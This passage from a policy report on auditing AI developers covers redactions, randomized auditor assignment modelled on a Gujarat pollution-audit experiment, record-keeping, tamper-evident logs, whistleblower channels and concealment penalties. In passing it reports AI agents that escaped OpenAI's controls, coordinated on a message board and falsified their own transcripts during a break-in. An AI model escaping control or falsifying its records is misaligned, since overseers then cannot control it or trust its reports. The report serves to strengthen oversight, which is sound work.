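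Both measures would protect secrets but weaken the audits somewhat. Employees may speak less freely when a colleague is watching. Few organisations can do this work, and a team restricted to one developer at a time would find it harder to notice that the developer's controls were unusually weak.

Security is a stronger reason to leave details such as exactly how agents escaped OpenAI's controls out of a published report. METR also left out the names of some outside services that nobody had publicly connected with the incident. This protected those companies and took little away from its findings.

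Customers also have a right to privacy, and auditors can answer most questions about how a developer trains and tests its models without customer data. Misuse is harder to audit, because an auditor who can't see any customer conversations has to trust the company's account of how often its safeguards let dangerous requests through, unless the company can remove identifying details and share the conversations.

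McCandlish's concern about a roadmap is also reasonable, and it can be sincere even if the developer has commercial reasons for secrecy. But safety and commercial reasons will often support the same redaction, and readers can't tell which mattered more. One of Reuters' sources pointed out that the information a company most wants to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge its risks. Most of these arguments justify withholding evidence from the public, but not from an auditor bound by confidentiality.

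### Changed conclusions and unverifiable ones

The Hugging Face investigation is the clearest case in which missing evidence affected an auditor's conclusions. With the first set of transcripts, METR did not know that agents had falsified records and could not tell how well the agents had cooperated. Missing evidence would also have led readers of the published version of Anthropic's August risk report to underestimate how fast the company's research was accelerating. In the May review, METR also came to a different view of the evidence from the one Anthropic's report supported, but it still accepted the company's conclusion.

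Outsiders mostly can't verify the November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. They can compare it with the scores of public models, but they can't check METR's reasons for attributing most of the change to AI. The pilot has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since readers don't know which supporting details the companies removed. There is no evidence in either case that the redactions made METR's conclusions wrong, because METR had already read the material the companies removed.

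## Ways to secure the evidence

METR objected to few redactions in its four-company pilot because it needs good relationships with AI developers. An auditor has less reason to please a developer that can't choose or drop it. Changing who appoints the auditor is also the remedy with the best evidence, although that evidence comes from factories in India.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered yearly outside audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, and reported to the state regulator.

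The rules let an audit firm work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But factories could still shop around for a lenient auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, heard from auditors and factories that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors had probably never taken them.

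#### The Gujarat experiment

The researchers and the regulator tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. This was nearly twice what the other factories reported paying, and enough to cover the work.
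- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the college staff also re-checked some factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed the factory within the limit.

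The new rules cut such false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the readings vary. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

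Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was just above the limit. More honest audits raised the chance of detection for every factory, but factories cleaned up only where a serious penalty was likely to follow. Better audits of AI developers may similarly produce better reports without making the developers much safer, unless someone acts on the reports.

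The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered. Every factory under the new rules got all of them, though the accuracy bonus began only in the second year, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The bonus may have mattered, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped when it began, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

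The new system cost about $1,300 per factory, and the researchers tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the regulator nor the auditor can influence the choice. The factory pays a fixed fee.

#### How far Gujarat resembles AI

The same reform would probably do less for AI audits than it did in Gujarat. Many auditors there seem to have invented their readings, and there is no sign that METR or Transluce does this, so there is less to correct. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms that could use the same equipment, while only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier developer.

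An AI audit is also harder to re-check than a smoke measurement, which a second team can repeat exactly. Two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer. A second team could still re-check the factual parts of an audit, for instance by rerunning a random fifth of the tests or rereading a random sample of transcripts.

Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit AI audits. They also think auditors in a market with few competitors have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without a regulator.

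#### California's proposals

In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency proposed something closer to the Gujarat model in a report to Governor Gavin Newsom, written after consulting a panel of four experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, and independent organisations would test whether developers met them during training, development and deployment.

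California would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence or lacked expertise. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also wants the state to consider assigning auditors to developers.

Revocable licences alone would probably achieve little. Gujarat's regulator could already withdraw an auditor's certificate, but nobody re-checked the readings, so it had little way of knowing which auditors deserved to lose theirs. California would need someone to inspect the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accountants, with the power to revoke accreditation. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between an AI developer and a firm that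 audits it.

Assigning auditors to developers would do more for auditors' independence than paying them from a central fund. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will go on working with them. A central fund would not relieve that pressure on METR, which already refuses payment from developers. Assignment would reduce it, because an auditor would no longer need a company's invitation.

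Developers can reasonably object to opening their most valuable secrets to strangers chosen by an official, who might be incompetent or have favourites. Choosing auditors at random from a licensed list, as Gujarat's software does, would deal with favouritism. Developers could still screen the auditors' staff for security risks and conflicts of interest, provided someone else could overrule a refusal.

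The plan is not binding, and assignment looks like one of its weaker parts because the panel only asked the state to consider it. The panel also proposed funding public computing with a surcharge on the fees companies pay to auditors, so it seems to expect companies to keep paying them. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators previously dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 from the bill that became SB 53, to meet opponents' concerns.

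California can build on SB 813 (independent verification organisations) and AB 1405 (a register of AI auditors), both of which have become law since their 2025 versions. A central fund could also come from outside the state. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a national body to accredit and fund evaluators.

### Duties to create and keep records

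Even an independent auditor can't check what a company never recorded. The 2012 order against Facebook required it to keep documents about its compliance for years, but the company had never tracked where its apps sent users' data. A record-keeping requirement for AI developers should therefore start by listing what they must record. The list might include every large training run, the result of every required safety test, what AI agents did and the reasoning they produced, and who approved each release.

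Requiring a developer to run particular tests and record the results also makes it harder for the developer to avoid learning about a danger, as long as someone else chooses the tests or checks how the developer ran them.

When a large developer removes sensitive information from a document it publishes under SB 53, the law already requires it to keep the full version for five years. The California panel would also require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would create a record on the subject that Anthropic redacted most heavily.

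#### Getting there before routine deletion

Reporting deadlines matter as well as storage periods. Suppose a developer automatically deletes its logs after a week. SB 53 usually gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, so the logs could be gone before the state heard about it. The panel wants to shorten the deadline to 48 hours, which would leave five days to order the company to keep the logs.

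American companies must preserve evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit or investigation, but it can be unclear when that duty begins. New York's attorney general has publicly invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct, and Mondaq warns companies that they may need to start preserving documents if they expect an investigation to follow. A rule that freezes all relevant records as soon as a model escapes its controls would reduce disputes about when the duty begins. It might have saved the message board that OpenAI wiped while repairing a crashed service, if OpenAI had recognised what its agents were using the board for.

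#### Tamper-evident logs

A tamper-evident log lets an auditor detect later changes to its entries. Software computes a fingerprint of each entry, a string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. Each fingerprint also covers the one before it, so altering an entry changes its fingerprint and every later one.

Every night, the developer sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as a regulator. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the entries. If an auditor later recomputes the chain and gets a different fingerprint from the one the developer sent, somebody has changed the log.

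The method is well established, and web browsers use public logs built on similar principles to catch fraudulent security certificates. But the method shows only that nobody changed the entries after the developer sent the fingerprint. An engineer could still leave something out or enter something false. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in falsified their own transcripts, and a tamper-evident log of those transcripts would have preserved the false versions.

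Auditors therefore also need a second record to compare with the first, as METR had when it traced messages on the agents' board to individual transcripts. Even a small random sample can reveal missing transcripts. If a tenth are missing, tracing 20 random messages gives an 88% chance of finding at least one gap, and tracing 50 gives more than 99%. For training runs, the second record could be of the electricity or chip time that a data centre used.

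Storing these records costs money, and they can contain customers' private data or details that would help an attacker. Encryption and strict access limits reduce those risks but do not eliminate them. Employees may also avoid writing things down if they know a regulator could read them. Record-keeping requirements are therefore most reliable for automatically generated logs and least reliable for the reasons behind a decision.

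### Assuming the worst about missing evidence

An adverse inference rule lets a decision-maker assume that missing evidence would have counted against the party that withheld or destroyed it. This reduces the benefit of deleting or withholding a record. The rule works best alongside a legal duty to keep records, because a missing record is much more suspicious when the law requires every developer to have one.

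American federal courts apply a strict version to lost electronic evidence, under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A judge works through several questions:

1. Should the company have preserved the information because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable?
2. Did the company lose it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it?
3. Is it impossible to restore the information or get it elsewhere?
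4. Did the loss harm the other side's case? If so, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, but no more than necessary.
5. Did the company intend to deprive the other side of the information? Only then can the judge presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case against the company.

Even gross carelessness is therefore not enough for an adverse inference. Some federal courts allowed one for negligence until the rule changed in 2015. Companies had complained that they were keeping enormous amounts of useless data for fear of losing a case over a deleted email.

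Proving intent is difficult but possible. A lawsuit by the game maker Epic over Google's app store revealed that Google had let employees decide whether to keep their internal chats, which were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. The judge found that Google had failed in its duty to preserve the chats, and told the jury in 2023 that it could infer that the deleted messages were unfavourable to Google. The jury found against Google, but there was plenty of other evidence, so nobody can tell how much the judge's instruction affected the verdict.

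The loss of OpenAI's message board would almost certainly not meet this test, because nothing suggests the company meant to hide anything. State courts follow their own rules, but California's also look for wilful suppression of evidence.

#### How strong the inference has to be

In the running example, a developer gains $200 million from a breach, the fine is $900 million, and a detected breach has a 0.5 chance of being fined. Withholding the decisive record cuts the chance of detection from 0.6 to 0.3. Deterring the breach again requires a chance of detection above 0.44, so an adverse inference would have to succeed in about 48% of the cases in which withholding would otherwise defeat the regulator. That success rate seems optimistic under a rule that requires proof of intent.

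A legislature could drop the intent requirement for records that the law specifically requires developers to keep. But honest companies lose records too. Suppose a compliant developer has a 10% chance of accidentally losing a required record, and the regulator treats every loss as a breach. If the fine has a 50% chance of being imposed, the developer can expect to lose $45 million to wrongful fines. A fairer rule would let the developer rebut the presumption of breach with other evidence, such as backups or an independent witness.

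Auditors can use a milder version without any law. Accountants who can't get the evidence they need may decline to give an opinion on a company's books. Similarly, an AI auditor could report a safety claim as "unconfirmed" whenever the developer fails to produce the record behind it, whatever the reason. A regulator could go further and withhold approval of a model until the developer provides the evidence. Withholding approval isn't an accusation, so it requires less proof than a fine.

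### Private interviews and whistleblower channels

Employees can tell an auditor which records exist. This matters most when the company chooses which documents the auditor sees, because an auditor can't ask for a file it doesn't know about. METR relied on nine OpenAI researchers to explain what was in its data and what was missing.

For private interviews to work, the auditor has to choose whom to see, and nobody else from the company should attend. The company should also confirm in writing that answering an auditor's questions does not breach anyone's duty of confidentiality. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI falls short of this because it includes a list of approved employees.

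Even a private interview can expose its source. If only three engineers knew about a failed test, the company can easily guess who mentioned it. An auditor can provide some cover by interviewing many more people than it needs, including some chosen at random. Thirty one-hour interviews would take less than a week of one employee's time, so the main drawback for the company is the loss of control.

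Developers worry that employees will reveal trade secrets that the audit doesn't require, or make mistaken or malicious accusations. The auditor's duty of confidentiality deals with most of the first problem. For the second, an auditor can treat interviews as leads and look for documents or tests that confirm what employees say before publishing anything.

A whistleblower channel lets employees report evidence even if no auditor has interviewed them. California's SB 53 bans retaliation against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to tell those who use it how they are responding to the report. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law.

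SB 53's whistleblower protections have two important gaps. They cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a problem in another department may have no protection. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act, but it does not list private auditors such as METR.

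The second gap matters because two of the researchers OpenAI fired say the company objected to their contact with outside safety organisations, which OpenAI disputes. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quotes one of them, Mikita Balesni, as saying that former colleagues "worry their personal phones will be searched" for messages to outsiders. An employee in that position would be safer going to the attorney general than to the on-site auditor, even though the auditor would understand the problem better.

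California's panel proposes extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. If the state licenses auditors, it could also protect employees who speak to them. New York already has a secure portal where AI workers can complain confidentially to its attorney general. It is too early to tell how useful such portals are for AI, but insiders can notice problems, as the Facebook engineer did with the data-sharing error in 2020.

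### Rules for redactions

Redactions keep readers of an audit report from seeing evidence that the auditor saw. The simplest remedy is to let the developer redact the public version but give a regulator the full one. SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in 2024, took this approach. It would have required an annual outside audit and made the developer keep the unredacted report for as long as the model was available plus five years. The attorney general could have seen that report on request.

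Newsom vetoed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026) says he worried about stifling innovation and about the dangers of smaller models that the bill would have exempted. Neither reason has much to do with the rule on reports.

The 2026 proposals would go further by requiring licensed auditors to give state regulators their findings without redactions, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The attorney general would not need to know what to ask for, and the developer could not edit the report first. With the full version of METR's November assessment, a state official could have examined whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for accelerating research.

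A state office holding unredacted reports would attract spies and thieves. The reports would also need to be exempt from public records requests, as incident reports already are in California. A regulator could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive passages at the developer's office and keeping only a cryptographic hash of the file, so that it could later prove what the report had contained.

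A regulator's copy doesn't inform the public, which has to trust that the regulator read it carefully. Letting auditors publicly challenge redactions helps a little and takes almost no effort. Anthropic already gives some evaluators this right. But an auditor may be unable to explain why a redacted passage matters without revealing what it said, and an auditor that wants to be invited back may not complain. SB 53 requires developers to describe what kind of information they have removed from their own documents and why, as far as they safely can.

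A neutral referee could settle the disputes that a public challenge can't. Both sides might agree on a retired judge with a technical adviser, who would read the disputed passage and decide within, say, ten days whether publishing it would help attackers or reveal a trade secret. The referee could also order a paraphrase. The judge in the HSBC case tried to do something similar, but a referee named in a contract or a law would have the authority he lacked.

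Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee over redactions, but the committee's members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, so they are not neutral. A referee with enough expertise and no ties to the industry would be hard to find. Nobody has tested these redaction rules against each other. For enforcement, the regulator's copy seems most valuable, because a regulator can act on what it reads.

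### A separate penalty for concealment

Raising the fine for a breach also gives the company a stronger incentive to hide the breach. A separate penalty for concealment avoids this problem because the company can escape that penalty by handing over the evidence.

In the running example, a developer that breaches and conceals the record gains $200 million and expects to lose $135 million, so the law needs to add at least $65 million to the expected loss. If authorities catch and punish concealment one time in five, the penalty for it must be at least $325 million, a fifth of which is $65 million.

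That is enough to deter a deliberate breach, but not to make a developer disclose an accidental one. A developer that discovers it has already broken a rule expects to lose $270 million if it hands over the record and $135 million if it hides it. The concealment penalty has to close this gap of $135 million, which takes a penalty of $675 million at the same odds. (These figures leave out the legal fees and other costs of hiding a record.)

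Leniency can reduce the concealment penalty required. If the regulator takes a quarter off the fine for a developer that hands over the record, the expected loss from disclosure falls to $202.5 million, still slightly more than the gain from a deliberate breach. The concealment penalty then needs to be only about $338 million. A much bigger discount would make it profitable to breach and confess.

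| | Breach and disclose | Breach and conceal |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment penalty | $270 million | $135 million |
| Concealment penalty of $325 million | $270 million | $200 million |
| Concealment penalty of $675 million | $270 million | $270 million |
| A quarter off the fine for disclosure, and a concealment penalty of $338 million | $202.5 million | About $203 million |

Better records also allow a smaller penalty. If tamper-evident logs and whistleblowers raised the chance of punishing concealment from one in five to one in two, a penalty of $270 million would be enough without any leniency.

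Authorities already punish concealment separately in some cases, as they did with Cruise's false report. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information during the review of its WhatsApp purchase, but did not reopen the approval. The EU's AI Act also allows large fines for obstructing an investigation. SB 53 caps the fine for a false statement at $1 million, which is far too low to deter a leading developer.

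The main objection is that a company might face a heavy penalty for an honest mistake, such as an employee overlooking a file among millions. The law can reduce this risk by punishing only deliberate concealment, or by letting a company correct its answer without penalty within a short period. But deliberate concealment would be hard to prove, so requiring that proof would lower the one-in-five chance.

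Settlements should also include a clause that reopens them if the company hid evidence. The FTC's $5 billion agreement with Facebook had no such clause. An honest company would lose nothing by agreeing to one.

### What a contract can do and what needs a law

Developers could write many of these remedies into the contracts they already sign with their auditors. The companies that signed the White House accord could even set up a shared fund to pay auditors and let an outsider assign them.

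| Remedy | What a voluntary contract can include | What needs a law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent appointment and payment | A shared fund, random assignment, re-checks | Making every developer take part; state licences for auditors |
| Record duties | A list of records, storage periods, fingerprints sent to an outsider | Fines for a developer that ignores the duty |
| Adverse inference | An "unconfirmed" verdict when evidence is missing | A presumption of breach that binds a court or regulator |
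| Interviews and whistleblowers | Private interviews, a waiver of confidentiality, a promise not to retaliate | Protection that the employer can't withdraw |
| Redaction rules | Public challenges, a referee, a full copy for the board or a regulator | A regulator's power to demand the full report; an exemption from public records requests |
| Concealment penalty | A modest agreed payment | A penalty large enough to deter |

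The last row reflects a limit in American contract law. Courts generally enforce an agreed payment only if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm from a breach, and refuse to enforce one meant as a punishment. METR would find it hard to show that a hidden file had cost it $325 million.

A developer can also refuse to sign a contract or let it expire. The companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so, and if one leaves a shared fund, the others must either accept stricter scrutiny than their competitor or leave too. Illinois's annual audit requirement will prevent the developers it covers from opting out of audits, but they will still be able to choose their auditors.

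An authority that already has a case against a developer can ask for most of these terms in a settlement without waiting for new legislation, much as the FTC tightened the rules for Facebook's assessments in 2019. A court can then punish a breach of the settlement, which gives a private auditor's findings some of the force they lack under a voluntary contract.
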